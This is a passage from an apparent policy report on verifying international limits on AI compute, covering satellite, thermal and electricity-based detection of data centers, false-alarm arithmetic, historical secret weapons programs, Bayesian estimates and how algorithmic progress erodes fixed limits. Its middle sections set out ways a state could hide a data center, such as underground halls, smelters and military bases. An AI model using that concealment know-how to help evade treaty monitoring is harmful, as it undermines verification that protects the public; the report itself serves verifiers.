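Koopmanschap and Barten use this result to support their conclusion that satellites reliably detect facilities above 10 megawatts, or about 10,000 H100s, and might fail below that. The test is too small to establish such a sharp boundary. A classifier that finds half of all small data centers would still miss four out of four one time in 16. The perfect score on large sites is also limited evidence of reliability. They don't give the number of sites in the sample, but if it included 30 large ones, a classifier that misses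 one in 20 would still find all 30 about a fifth of the time.

A verifier can also learn little from the known sites in such a sample about owners who try to avoid attention. Some data centers would be hard to find even if their owners weren't hiding them. Epoch AI notes that a standard Amazon hall has no obvious cooling fans outside but can hold tens of thousands of Amazon's Trainium chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less viable as chips are packed more densely. Koopmanschap and Barten accept that their figure rests on a single analysis. The figure could also be too pessimistic, because intelligence agencies have better images and more analysts than Clymer did.

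The paper doesn't report how often the classifier mistook an ordinary building for a data center. For a national search, that error rate matters as much as the number of data centers the classifier missed.

### How the signs fade as sites get smaller

Smaller data centers use the same cooling equipment as other buildings, which is a better reason than Clymer's test to expect difficulty detecting those below 10 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten compared typical data center designs with a US survey of commercial buildings.

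| Facility | Heat to remove | Typical cooling | How common similar equipment is in the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100s | 10 MW | Tall arrays of cooling towers on the ground, or a large water-cooled chiller plant | 43 percent of commercial buildings above 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, but only 3 percent of the rest do |
| 1,000 H100s | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers on a roof or a concrete pad | 3 percent of commercial buildings have central chillers, including hospitals, hotels and supermarkets |
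| 100 H100s | 0.1 MW | Two to six small cooling units with outdoor condensers | 43 percent of commercial buildings have packaged air conditioning |

Ten thousand H100s fit into a building of roughly 2,000 square meters, about the size of a large supermarket. Few buildings that small have cooling towers, and those that do usually have small units on the roof. A tall array on the ground next to a building this size would be a good reason to examine it more closely.

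However, the operator could use air-cooled chillers instead of cooling towers. Cooling towers become economical at around 5 to 10 megawatts, but Stargate Abilene uses air-cooled chillers at a far larger scale. One of these chillers removes around a megawatt of heat, so 10,000 H100s would need about ten, plus spares. That many would still look odd beside a supermarket-sized building, but fairly normal if the chips were in one wing of a large hospital or factory.

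One or two chillers could cool 1,000 H100s, so an analyst would have little reason to single out the building. A hundred H100s fit inside a 12-meter shipping container, and their condensers look like those of any small business. Sharper images wouldn't help, because the cooling equipment is the same as what ordinary buildings use. Drones and aircraft can photograph a building from the side and capture details of about a centimeter, but only on the outside. They also need permission to enter the country's airspace.

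### What thermal images add

An ordinary image can show that a building has chillers, and a thermal image can help show whether they are running. Thermal images record infrared radiation from surfaces, so warm walls, condensers and transformers stand out, even at night. Wasil and colleagues consider thermal imaging particularly promising for finding data centers hidden from view, because their heat is difficult to mask.

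Until recently the public had only coarse thermal images. Hydrosat (2026) sells them with 30-meter pixels and a stated temperature error of less than 2 degrees. On 30 March 2026 the British company SatVu launched HotSat-2, a much sharper satellite with 3.5-meter pixels. SatNews' *SatVu Initiates Commercial Operations for HotSat-2 Thermal Satellite* (2026) gives June as the start of its commercial service. In The National's *Heat-tracking satellite can see inside conflict zone buildings* (2026), SatVu's chief executive says that HotSat-2 can see a vehicle, while the American Landsat and European Copernicus satellites can see a building.

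The pixel counts support him. A 2,000-square-meter data center covers about two of Hydrosat's pixels, so its heat blends with that of the car park and the street. It covers about 160 of HotSat-2's smaller pixels, enough to tell the hall from the cooling plant. But a 12-meter container covers only two or three HotSat-2 pixels, and one of the large fans in Omaha covers about two, so the satellite can show that something there is warm but not what it is.

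HotSat-2's thermal camera can't see through walls, so analysts have to infer activity inside a building from the heat outside, according to SlashGear's *This UK Satellite's Thermal Camera Raises Major Privacy Concerns*. SatVu says this is enough to tell whether a particular pump at a nuclear reactor is running. If so, a verifier could also use the satellite to learn when a new data center starts operating, or whether one that should be switched off is still running.

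A building's temperature in a satellite image is a poor guide to the amount of computing inside. The sun can deliver about a kilowatt per square meter at noon, so the roof of a 2,000-square-meter warehouse receives up to 2 megawatts of sunlight. Images taken at night avoid most of this effect, but wind and the roofing material still affect the reading. Cooling towers remove much of their heat by evaporating water, so they may be only slightly warmer than their surroundings. A verifier would do better to compare several images of the same building than to estimate its power use from one.

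Other industrial sites also appear hot in thermal images. Payload's *SatVu Plans to Target Data Center Market with HotSat-2* includes an image from SatVu's first satellite in which a cryptocurrency mine in Rockdale, Texas, stands out by its heat. From above, a verifier might well mistake the mine for an AI data center. The satellite's camera failed after about six months of operation in 2023, which shows how much the public supply of sharp thermal images depends on one company. SatVu plans eight satellites, and DataCentreNews UK reports the company's claim that a future constellation could pass over a site up to 20 times a day.

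The United States is thought to have powerful thermal satellites, but shares their images only with its closest intelligence partners. In a dispute, a government can publish commercial images without revealing what its own satellites can see.

### What electricity records add

A data center hidden inside an ordinary building still needs power. Utilities know how much power each large customer uses, and an AI data center's use is unusual because it barely falls at night. An analyst can express this as a load factor, the average demand divided by the peak. An office complex that draws 10 megawatts for ten hours a day and 3 megawatts for the other fourteen averages 5.9 megawatts, so its load factor is 59 percent. A data center whose demand varies evenly between 9 and 10 megawatts has a load factor of about 95 percent.

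The search should include average loads below 10 megawatts. Epoch AI estimates that AI data centers use 60 to 80 percent of their power capacity on average, because of idle time and maintenance. A site built for 10 megawatts might therefore average only 6 to 8, and a verifier who looked only for loads of 10 megawatts or more would miss it.

Many customers besides data centers use power around the clock. Koopmanschap and Barten list smelters, chip factories, paper mills, chemical plants and large hospitals among those at around 10 megawatts. At 1 megawatt they also list hotels, cold-storage warehouses, telephone exchanges and supermarkets with a lot of refrigeration. At 100 kilowatts there may be millions of similar customers in the United States alone.

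Cryptocurrency mines are the hardest to distinguish from AI data centers because they are also buildings full of computers that run day and night. The US Energy Information Administration has identified 137 mines in the United States, with individual sites of up to 500 megawatts and an estimated combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts. This combined capacity is about half the facility power of all 99 sites in Epoch AI's catalog. An owner could also replace mining machines with AI chips and keep drawing the same power from the same connection, so verifiers would need to revisit mines they had already checked.

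There are also many ordinary data centers. In 2023 Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim estimated how many the world had:

- 335 to 1,325 above 10 megawatts, with 70 percent confidence
- 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts

They thought the first figure was probably too low, because it left out many Chinese facilities and many that companies run for their own use. They didn't count sites above 1 megawatt. Koopmanschap and Barten put the number of such sites between 1,325 and 30,000, although the lower end should be 335, since there might be no more than 335 sites above 10 megawatts. The estimates predate most of the AI construction boom, so a verifier should expect more large sites today.

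A data center that generates its own power can stay out of the utility's records. An operator could run gas turbines, or put the chips inside a power plant, which Wasil and colleagues list as a way to evade monitoring. Fuel deliveries could reveal a diesel-powered site, since 10 megawatts would require around 60,000 liters a day, or about two tanker trucks, but a site on a gas pipeline would need no deliveries. American policies that encourage data centers to generate their own power may also make private power plants too common to arouse suspicion.

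A more basic problem is that the government under suspicion may own the utility, and it could list a data center as a smelter or leave it out of the records. The verifier could ask to put its own meters on the grid, or an intelligence agency could steal the utility's data, as Wasil and colleagues suggest. Stolen data would be harder to falsify in advance, but the agency might not want to reveal that it had the data.

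National electricity totals are too imprecise to reveal a 10-megawatt data center. Economists have compared China's electricity use with its reported growth to test whether the growth figures were exaggerated, and Wasil and colleagues suggest a similar check for data centers. If a country uses 500 gigawatts on average and loses 5 percent of that in its power lines, the losses come to 25 gigawatts, or 2,500 times the demand of a 10-megawatt data center. A small error in the estimate of the losses would hide dozens of these data centers. Records from a single substation are far more useful, because 10 megawatts may be a large part of the total there.

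### How many false alarms a search would produce

A detector that is right 99 percent of the time sounds reliable, but nearly all the buildings in a country are not data centers. The number of false alarms is roughly:

**candidate buildings × false-positive rate = sites that need a second look**

Suppose a country has 5 million commercial and industrial buildings. In the search for sites of 10,000 H100s, assume that the software wrongly flags one ordinary building in a thousand. In the search for smaller sites, assume that it flags every building with the typical cooling equipment, and that such equipment is as common there as in the US survey. An analyst takes half an hour to examine each flagged building in better images and works 1,600 hours a year.

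| Size of site sought | Buildings wrongly flagged | Sites needing a second look | Analysts needed for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100s | 0.1 percent | 5,000 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 H100s | 3 percent | 150,000 | 47 |
| 100 H100s | 43 percent | 2,150,000 | 670 |

The first search is easily affordable. If the country had five hidden sites of that size and the software flagged them all, about one flag in a thousand would be real. If analysts then cleared 98 percent of the false alarms, about 100 would remain to be investigated along with the five real sites. At 18 visits a year, the New START quota, inspectors would need almost six years to visit them all, so the verifier would have to rule out most of the remaining false alarms by other means.

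For 1,000 H100s, the same 98 percent would leave 3,000 buildings to inspect, and for 100 H100s it would leave 43,000. No government would accept that many foreign inspections of its hotels and supermarkets. Better software would reduce these numbers, but only if it used evidence other than the cooling equipment.

Electricity records can serve as a second test. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that they are independent of satellite images, since a building that looks normal may still draw an unusual amount of power. This is true of attempts to hide a site, but less so of false alarms. A factory that runs day and night needs both constant power and a large cooling plant, so it is likely to be flagged by both tests. If 1 percent of the 5,000 flagged buildings had a large, flat load, the records would reduce the list to 50, but if 20 percent did, 1,000 would remain. Comparing the addresses with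 business registers would probably remove many of these, because a site registered as a paper mill, for example, should also receive wood and ship paper.

After the first full search, the verifier could concentrate on new construction. If builders add 2 percent to the stock each year, the verifier would have 100,000 new buildings to check, and the same software would wrongly flag only about 100. Free images would show when builders cleared the land, and analysts could buy sharper ones before anyone installed the chips. A party could avoid this search by moving its chips into an old factory that already had a large power connection and cooling equipment, so analysts would also need to watch existing buildings for new generators, chillers and cables.

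## Estimate whether a hidden site would be found

A government that wants to hide a data center can choose a place where satellites and electricity records reveal little. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that verifiers couldn't rule out concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. They don't give a probability, and they list active concealment among the parts of their analysis that need more work.

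They do suggest an upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster. They expect that a more thorough search for owners would leave about a million of the 20.2 million H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's data for 2025 untraced. That limit might hold for a smuggler, but a government could also take chips from companies whose purchases are well documented. Electricity would probably limit a hidden cluster to fewer chips, because a million H100s in one place would need about a gigawatt.

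### Where a state could hide a site

| Hiding place | What becomes hard to see | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Underground | The hall and most of its equipment | Excavation, entrances, power supply, waste heat |
| Inside a factory that uses a lot of power | The constant load and the cooling plant | Low output for the power used, chip deliveries, unusual staff |
| On a military base | Anything that an observer would have to enter the base to see | Construction, cooling equipment and power supply, as seen from above |

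A hall for 10,000 H100s has a floor of about 2,000 square meters. If it is 6 meters high, building it underground means removing 12,000 cubic meters of rock. Rock expands by roughly half when broken, so this would fill about 1,800 truckloads of 10 cubic meters each. Satellites could record the digging, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* cautions that the available methods may not distinguish a data center from other underground construction.

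A hidden data center still has to release its heat. Ten megawatts warms about 240 liters of water per second by 10°C, which might be noticeable in a stream but not in a large river or the sea. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* warns that inspectors would struggle to find underwater data centers, or other hidden ones with strong security.

A hidden site's electricity use is easier to disguise as that of a heavy industrial user. An aluminum smelter needs around 14 megawatt-hours per tonne, so one that makes 250,000 tonnes a year draws about 400 megawatts. Ten thousand H100s would add 2.5 percent to that. A verifier would have to know both the smelter's output and its efficiency to within a couple of percent to notice the difference. A site with 100,000 H100s would add 25 percent, which is much harder to explain.

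Military bases have guards, restricted airspace and sometimes their own power plants, so none of these would look out of place around a hidden data center. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that 100,000 H100s would need about 130 megawatts, or 1.3 kilowatts per chip, compared with the one kilowatt used elsewhere in this report. It notes that the reactors on some aircraft carriers can supply that much, so a state might generate the power covertly. But rival intelligence services already watch military bases closely and would probably notice a new building there sooner than in an industrial suburb.

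None of these places hides the purchase of the chips, although the gap in the trade records may be too small to notice.

### What people could reveal

Human sources are also less likely to learn of smaller sites, which employ fewer people and attract less public attention. Still, a source inside a project could reveal what satellite images can't show, such as the project's purpose. Five of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include protection for whistleblowers, and four include human intelligence or interviews. Only two include monitoring where AI researchers work, and only two include intercepting communications.

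Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, the technical body would depend mainly on intelligence gathered by the parties for leads, and the United States and China would both continue to carry out independent verification. This avoids the need for an international spy agency, but a party may withhold a tip to protect its source.

**Whistleblowers and defectors.** Scher and colleagues think people inside a secret AI project might come forward because they fear what they are building. The risk of exposure could also deter a government from starting such a project. They recommend an anonymous reporting channel, but even that is of limited use to someone whose phone and family are under surveillance, so the most valuable reports may come from people who have already left the country.

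**Interviews.** Scher proposes that intelligence agencies start with the people and organizations most likely to do restricted research, then talk to researchers and those close to them. It is easy to rehearse for a single interview but harder to prepare twenty supposed colleagues for separate ones, because the interviewers can ask about details nobody thought to rehearse, such as who fixed the cooling system last winter.

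**Missing researchers.** In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that leading Western physicists had stopped publishing on uranium fission. He wrote to Stalin that they were probably working on a bomb. A drop in publications is a weaker clue in AI, where companies already keep much of their research secret. Suppose a country has 30,000 people with the relevant skills, and 2 percent of them drop out of public view each year for ordinary reasons. A secret project that recruited 100 people would add only 100 disappearances to those 600. The verifier would do better to look for clusters, such as a dozen specialists in one narrow subject who all leave within a few months.

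**Procurement.** A data center needs many specialized components besides chips, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that suppliers' records could expose a hidden one. Secret purchasing also involves many foreigners. HotNews.ro's *Cu mai mulți ani înainte de scandalul de spionaj de la Nvidia* relays a New York Times report that China's Ministry of State Security is covertly helping Chinese companies obtain advanced chips. The newspaper cited security and intelligence officials in Asia, the United States and Europe, so several foreign services seem to know about the operation. Its details became public only now, although the commission leading the wider technology effort was set up by Xi Jinping in 2023. Foreign services may therefore know about a purchasing network long before anyone can discuss it openly, and they may still not know where the chips went.

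**Money and communications.** Scher suggests that financial intelligence could detect payments for hiring or for renting chips. He also proposes sting operations, in which agents pretend to recruit staff or rent chips for a secret project. These could work well against a company or a criminal group, but they pose little threat to a government that recruits its own citizens at home. Intercepted messages could help if staff are careless, but a disciplined project can keep its computers offline and stop its staff from using phones.

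### How many people would know

There is no public count of the people a secret AI data center would require. The figures below are rough guesses for each size of project, and they include the people who build the site.

| People involved | 1,000 H100s | 10,000 H100s | 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Builders and installers | 50 | 300 | 2,000 |
| Operators, technicians and guards | 30 | 100 | 400 |
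| AI researchers and engineers | 30 | 100 | 300 |
| Buyers, officials and utility staff | 10 | 50 | 150 |
| Total | 120 | 550 | 2,850 |

A staff of 100 operators and guards can fill about 18 posts around the clock, which is reasonable for a 10-megawatt site. The number of researchers is the least certain estimate, because a state that only wanted to copy a known model would need fewer, and AI systems may do some of their work.

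If each person has the same small chance *p* of exposing the project in a given year, and their decisions are independent, then:

**chance that nobody exposes it = (1 − p)^(people × years)**

With *p* at one in 1,000, a project of 550 people would have a 19 percent chance of going three years without exposure. But many of those people might believe the site was legal. A plumber may know that he worked on a data center but not that his government failed to declare it. If only 150 people knew the site was undeclared, the chance would rise to 64 percent.

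The result depends almost entirely on *p*, which nobody can measure in advance. Past weapons programs give some idea of how low *p* can be.

### Five secret weapons programs

| Program | Approximate time hidden | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|
| Natanz, Iran | 2 years, from 2000 to 2002 | An exiled opposition group |
| Fordow, Iran | 3 years, from 2006 to 2009 | Western intelligence services |
| Reactor near Deir ez-Zor, Syria | 6 years, from 2001 to 2007 | Photographs taken inside the building |
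| Uranium enrichment in Iraq | 10 years, from 1981 to 1991 | A war, a defector and then inspectors |
| Soviet biological weapons | 15 years, from 1974 to 1989 | A defector |

The times run from roughly when work began to when outsiders obtained strong evidence or made the site public. Intelligence services may have known earlier. The figure for Natanz covers only the enrichment plant, not Iran's enrichment research, which Iran had kept secret since about 1985.

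**Natanz.** Iran built part of its Natanz plant underground. The National Council of Resistance of Iran announced the plant's existence in August 2002, and commercial satellite images later helped outside analysts identify what Iran was building. Some of these analysts suspect that a foreign intelligence service gave the group its information. Either way, the analysts knew which of the country's many construction sites to examine because of a tip.

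Iran built its second enrichment plant, **Fordow**, inside a mountain on a Revolutionary Guard base, combining two of the hiding places above. In September 2009 Iran told the IAEA about the plant, apparently because it had learned that the plant had been discovered. Days later, the American, British and French leaders revealed it publicly. American officials said they had followed the project for years, but they haven't published a full account of how they found it.

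Syria enclosed a nuclear reactor in plain walls and a roof, so satellite images showed a large box in the desert. Photographs taken inside the building identified it as a reactor. Israeli agents reportedly copied them from a Syrian official's computer, and Israel bombed the site in September 2007.

**Iraq** expanded its secret enrichment work after Israel bombed its Osirak reactor in 1981. IAEA inspectors visited the Tuwaitha nuclear center about twice a year to check the declared material, while Iraqi scientists did undeclared work elsewhere on the site. After the Gulf War in 1991, a defector described the program to American officials. Inspectors then photographed trucks carrying enrichment equipment away.

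The Soviet Union joined the treaty banning biological weapons while expanding an enormous program to make them. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and American officials suspected otherwise but couldn't prove it. Ten years later Vladimir Pasechnik, a scientist in the program, defected to Britain and described it.

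In at least four of the five cases, people or stolen photographs convinced outsiders. The median time hidden was six years. A verifier who took that long would be far too late to stop a training run that lasts weeks, so the best opportunity to find a site is during construction.

The Soviet case also suggests how low the chance of exposure per person can be. The program eventually employed tens of thousands of people. If it averaged 20,000 over the 15 years before Pasechnik's defection, it accumulated 300,000 person-years. At one exposure per 300,000 person-years, a project of 550 people would have about a half-percent chance of exposure in three years, compared with 81 percent at the earlier rate of one per 1,000 person-years.

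The Soviet rate is probably too low for most countries today. Few Soviet scientists could travel, many employees knew little beyond their own laboratory, and Western services may have had sources they never revealed. But the gap between half a percent and 81 percent is a reason not to assume that a secret must leak because several hundred people share it.

The table is biased because it includes only programs that somebody found. It is also an imperfect comparison for AI. Enriched uranium and anthrax leave particles that a laboratory can identify, but computation leaves no such particles. Scher expects AI research to be harder to detect than past weapons programs, because data centers and chips are its only inputs with a notable physical footprint and the research may need relatively few chips. However, verifiers now have far more commercial satellite images than they had in 2002.

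### How the evidence combines

No single method needs to be reliable if several methods fail for different reasons. For independent methods:

**chance of escape = miss rate of method 1 × miss rate of method 2 × …**

The miss rate is the chance that a method fails to reveal a site that exists. The table below gives illustrative average miss rates for five methods, for a hidden site of 10,000 H100s over two years. The last two columns give the rates for a careful host and a careless one, which the verifier considers equally likely.

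| Method | Average miss rate | Careless host | Careful host |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites | 60 percent | 30 percent | 90 percent |
| Electricity records | 70 percent | 45 percent | 95 percent |
| Procurement and chip records | 60 percent | 30 percent | 90 percent |
| Human sources | 70 percent | 45 percent | 95 percent |
| Intercepted communications | 80 percent | 65 percent | 95 percent |
| All five methods miss | 14 percent, if independent | 1 percent | 69 percent |

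Each method alone would miss the site more often than not, but multiplying the average miss rates gives an estimated 14 percent chance that all five would miss it (0.6 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.8 ≈ 0.14).

This is too optimistic, because a host that hides its cooling equipment well will probably also screen its staff, buy its chips through intermediaries and ban mobile phones. A careless host would almost certainly be caught, but a careful one would have a 69 percent chance of escaping detection. If the two types are equally likely, the overall chance of escape is about 35 percent, even though the average miss rates are the same.

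Other causes can defeat several methods at once. A government that controls the utility, the customs office and the factory's owner can make all three sets of records agree. A hostile intelligence service may have an informer inside the verification agency who tells the host which leads the agency is following. To reduce this problem, verifiers should prefer methods that depend on different people and countries. A South Korean record of memory chip deliveries and a thermal image from a British satellite are more independent than two reports from the same ministry.

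Sometimes one method makes another more effective. Analysts might miss a building when searching satellite images of a whole country, but easily find its cooling equipment after a defector names the town. At Natanz, for example, the tip gave image analysts a small area to study. Multiplying the methods' miss rates ignores this effect, so it could overstate the chance that a site escapes detection.

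### From a failed search to a judgment

Suppose the verifier searches for two years and finds nothing. That result is more likely if there is no hidden site, so the verifier should become less suspicious. How much less depends on the chance of escape and on the prior, which is the probability the verifier gave to a hidden site before the search. Bayes' rule combines them:

**probability of a hidden site after finding nothing = prior × chance of escape ÷ (prior × chance of escape + 1 − prior)**

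If the prior probability of a hidden site is 10 percent and such a site has a 35 percent chance of escaping detection, the probability that one exists after a search finds nothing is 0.1 × 0.35 ÷ (0.035 + 0.9), or about 3.7 percent. The formula assumes that the search produces no false alarms.

| Prior | After the search, if 14 percent of sites escape | If 35 percent escape | If 69 percent escape |
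|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 0.1 percent | 0.4 percent | 0.7 percent |
| 10 percent | 1.5 percent | 3.7 percent | 7.1 percent |
| 50 percent | 12 percent | 26 percent | 41 percent |

The last column may be the most realistic for a rival superpower, since a government that decided to violate such an important treaty would presumably be careful. In that case, two years of searching would reduce a 10 percent suspicion only to 7 percent.

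People will disagree strongly about the prior. An optimist could argue that any government worried enough about AI to sign a treaty would be too worried to break it. A pessimist could reply that slightly better AI would still give either side a military advantage, and that each would be tempted to pursue it if it thought the other was cheating. Satellite images can't settle this disagreement, but the verifier can publish results for several priors so that each government can see how much of its remaining suspicion comes from the evidence.

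A positive clue raises the probability that a hidden site exists. Suppose an informant reports a secret data center, and such a report is 20 times as likely if the site exists as if it doesn't. If the prior probability was 10 percent, or odds of 1 to 9, the report raises the odds to 20 to 9, which is a probability of 69 percent. That is a good reason to request a challenge inspection, but it is far from proof.

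If a second agency repeats the same informant's story and the verifier counts it as separate evidence, the probability rises from 69 to 98 percent without any new information. This mistake can be serious. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American claims about mobile biological weapons laboratories relied heavily on one informant, code-named Curveball, who later admitted that he had lied. Verifiers should therefore trace each report to its original source before combining it with others.

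### How far a covert project could get

The most detailed public attempt to model a hidden AI project is a supplement to *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project scenario that presents Plan A. In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to slow down, and the world delays superintelligence until 2040.

According to Astral Codex Ten's summary, *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the two countries would find about 98.5 percent of existing chips. Most of these are in enormous data centers, and the countries would trace the rest through customer records from companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. China might hide the remaining 1.5 percent and use them to train military AI, but it would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage that way. Scott Alexander, who wrote the summary, also contributed some of the plan's text, so he isn't an independent reviewer.

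The supplement itself estimates that China could acquire between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing power (an 80 percent range) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. This assumes that China begins diverting chips a year before the agreement and does so competently, and that the United States carries out the plan's policies competently. Alexander's 1.5 percent is close to the pessimistic end of the range. The median is about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, which doesn't account for the chance that someone finds them later.

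In one branch of the scenario, the covert project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, when the world has around 200 million. The model treats computing power as a main driver of AI progress, so a project with this little advances slowly unless it gets better algorithms from elsewhere. The plan estimates about a 10 percent chance that such a project would match top human experts by 2040 without being detected, and about a 50 percent chance that the agreement itself would collapse or seriously weaken by then. In a podcast summary of the plan, Rodriguez and Cox also say that a project using smuggled chips couldn't keep pace, and that about 99 percent of the relevant computing power is in large data centers that governments can declare.

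The historical cases are consistent with the 10 percent figure but don't confirm it. The agreement would have to last about eleven years to reach 2040, and the Soviet program is the only one in the table that stayed hidden longer. But the 10 percent is the chance that a project both escapes detection and reaches the top human level, so the chance of staying hidden must be at least as high and could be much higher.

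The assumption about diverted chips is easier to challenge. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought about 3 percent of the world's stock to China by the end of 2025, twice the 1.5 percent that Alexander assumes would be hidden. Many of those chips are probably in commercial data centers that China could declare, so they aren't all available for a secret project. Still, a government with an existing smuggling network might prepare for longer than a year. The same percentage also represents more chips as the world stock grows. At 200 million H100-equivalents, 1.5 percent is 3 million, several times the number that Epoch AI thinks smugglers had moved.

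In *Plan A*, a post published the day after the plan's release, Larsen (2026) acknowledges that team members had different intuitions about the risk from covert projects and remain substantially uncertain. He thinks more research could improve the estimate considerably.

A participant in the AI Futures Project's online discussion of the scenario argued that the American and Chinese governments could probably give a secret project more computing power and knowledge than any outsider could. If researchers found a much more efficient algorithm and shared it with both governments, each could run it on hidden chips, and having only a few hidden chips would offer less protection.

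Wear might shrink a hidden cluster over time. Some critics of the plan expect most chips to fail after about five years of use, which would be a serious problem for a project that couldn't buy replacements. But at the replacement rate in the supercomputing study that Avellar and Grunewald cite, the cluster would still have about 95 percent of its chips after ten years, although older chips may fail more often.

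Koopmanschap and Barten's finding is compatible with the AI Futures Project's optimism. They ask whether a verifier can rule out a hidden site, while the project asks whether the site would produce a decisive advantage before it was found. A hidden site could violate a fixed cap on training runs much sooner than it could gain such an advantage. At 40 percent utilization, the 500,000 H100-equivalents in the scenario would reach 10²⁵ FLOP in about 14 hours. Even 10,000 would need only 29 days, so a covert project far behind the leading companies could still break the limit long before it was found.

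## Work out how long a limit stays checkable

A limit fixed in chips or FLOP gives less protection each year because better algorithms and data reduce the computation a given capability requires, newer chips fit more computing power into a smaller site, and developers are learning to spread one training run over distant sites.

### How fast algorithms improve

Researchers usually express algorithmic progress as the factor by which the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls each year. At 3× a year, matching a model that takes 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train today would take 10²⁵ FLOP in two years.

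The 3× figure comes from Ho and colleagues, who in 2024 compared 231 language models released between 2012 and 2023. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives their result as a halving every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That interval converts to between 1.8× and 6.3× a year, close to the 2× to 6× in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a much wider interval with updated data, from 1.5× to 64×.

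*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts models tested on different benchmarks on one capability scale, then compares their scores with their training compute and release dates to estimate how quickly algorithms become more efficient. Its central estimate is 6× a year, with a range of 1× to 50×. For the models with the most efficient algorithms, the estimate is about 9× a year.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates how quickly the computation needed to match an existing capability falls. For each score on a benchmark index, MIRI found the models that had reached it with the least training compute so far and measured how fast that minimum fell between 2023 and 2025. Across scores, it fell by a median of 16× a year and a weighted average of about 60× a year.

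The average depends heavily on which scores and models are included. In the full results of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, the rate is almost 30,000× for a score of 45 but only 2× for a score of 50. A reader objected that two inefficient models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, explained the high figures. Without them, the average fell to 44×, while the median stayed at 16×. MIRI's forecast for the following year was 20×, with an 80 percent interval of 2× to 200×.

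Newer estimates still differ widely. In February 2026 Anson Ho of Epoch AI reviewed the evidence and guessed 10× a year, with an 80 percent interval of 2× to 50×. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites Gundlach and colleagues, who studied the falling price of using open models and estimated 3.2× after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. In 2025 Dario Amodei guessed about 4×, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*.

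The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Ho and colleagues' 2024 figure covers only pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of training. MIRI's also includes some gains from later stages and from distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's answers. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of the larger model's capabilities using 3 percent of its training compute. The saving looks so large because it leaves out the compute used to train the larger model. Some recent models may also score higher because they were trained for the tests.

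The rate a verifier should use depends on what a violator wants. A state that wants to copy an existing model can learn from that model's answers, so the catch-up rate is the better guide. A state that wants to surpass every existing model has no stronger model to learn from, so one of the slower estimates probably fits better.

### What progress does to a limit

The time until a smaller cluster can do the same job is:

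**years = log(chips needed today ÷ chips needed later) ÷ log(yearly progress)**

Suppose a capability needs 100,000 H100-equivalents today, and the length of the run stays the same.

| Yearly progress | Source of the rate | Until 10,000 are enough | Until 1,000 are enough | Until 16 are enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 2.1 years | 4.2 years | 8.0 years |
| 6× | *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 1.3 years | 2.6 years | 4.9 years |
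| 10× | Epoch AI | 1 year | 2 years | 3.8 years |
| 16× | MIRI, median | 10 months | 1.7 years | 3.2 years |
| 60× | MIRI, weighted average | 7 months | 1.1 years | 2.1 years |

Satellite searches start to become unreliable at roughly 10,000 H100s, and the draft treaty's threshold for declaring a cluster is 16. A violator could get down to either number sooner by accepting a longer run. If 100,000 chips need 29 days, 10,000 can already do the same work in 290 days.

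The table assumes that progress continues at the same rate under the agreement, which might not happen. Training compute for the largest models has grown about 5× a year, and some of the measured progress may depend on that growth. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared older and newer training methods in small experiments. At 10¹⁵ FLOP, all the improvements it tested together reduced the compute needed by a factor of only about 8. The saving grew with the size of the run, and most of it came from the move to the Transformer design that most language models now use and from a better balance between model size and data.

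The experiments stopped at about 10¹⁸ FLOP, so their results have to be extrapolated a long way to apply to modern runs. But if the pattern holds, a cap on training runs would slow the progress that undermines the cap. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which capabilities stop improving once training compute stops growing. It also suggests that researchers under a lasting constraint might learn to make better use of small runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent.

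AI systems could also speed up research on algorithms. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* points out that algorithmic progress mostly comes from ordinary research and engineering, which developers may automate relatively early. The draft treaty would let finished models keep running, and some of them could work on better algorithms, so a verifier should not treat 3× as a safe upper bound.

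Hardware improves more slowly. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that AI chip performance per dollar has grown 49 percent a year since 2023. At that rate, the price of a given amount of computing power falls to a tenth in just under six years. Newer chips also make computing power easier to hide because fewer are needed. About 4,300 of Google's TPUv7 chips match 10,000 H100s.

Hidden chips don't get faster, however, so a cheater benefits from better hardware only by obtaining new chips, which production tracking is meant to prevent. But a better algorithm can reach a hidden site in a published paper or on a memory stick.

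### Runs spread over many small sites

A cheater could set up thousands of clusters in separate buildings, each below the draft treaty's 16-chip threshold, and train one model across them over the internet. The treaty forbids this, but each cluster would be legal on its own, so if inspectors found one, its owner could deny any connection to the others.

The treaty's bandwidth rule doesn't solve the problem, because an ordinary internet connection is slower than the rule's limit of 25 gigabits per second. Slow connections make training harder, though. At 1 gigabit per second, the 64-second exchange of results in the earlier example would take 27 minutes. Even if the nodes exchanged results only once every 500 one-second steps, the run would take about four times as long, so they would have to compress the data or exchange it even less often.

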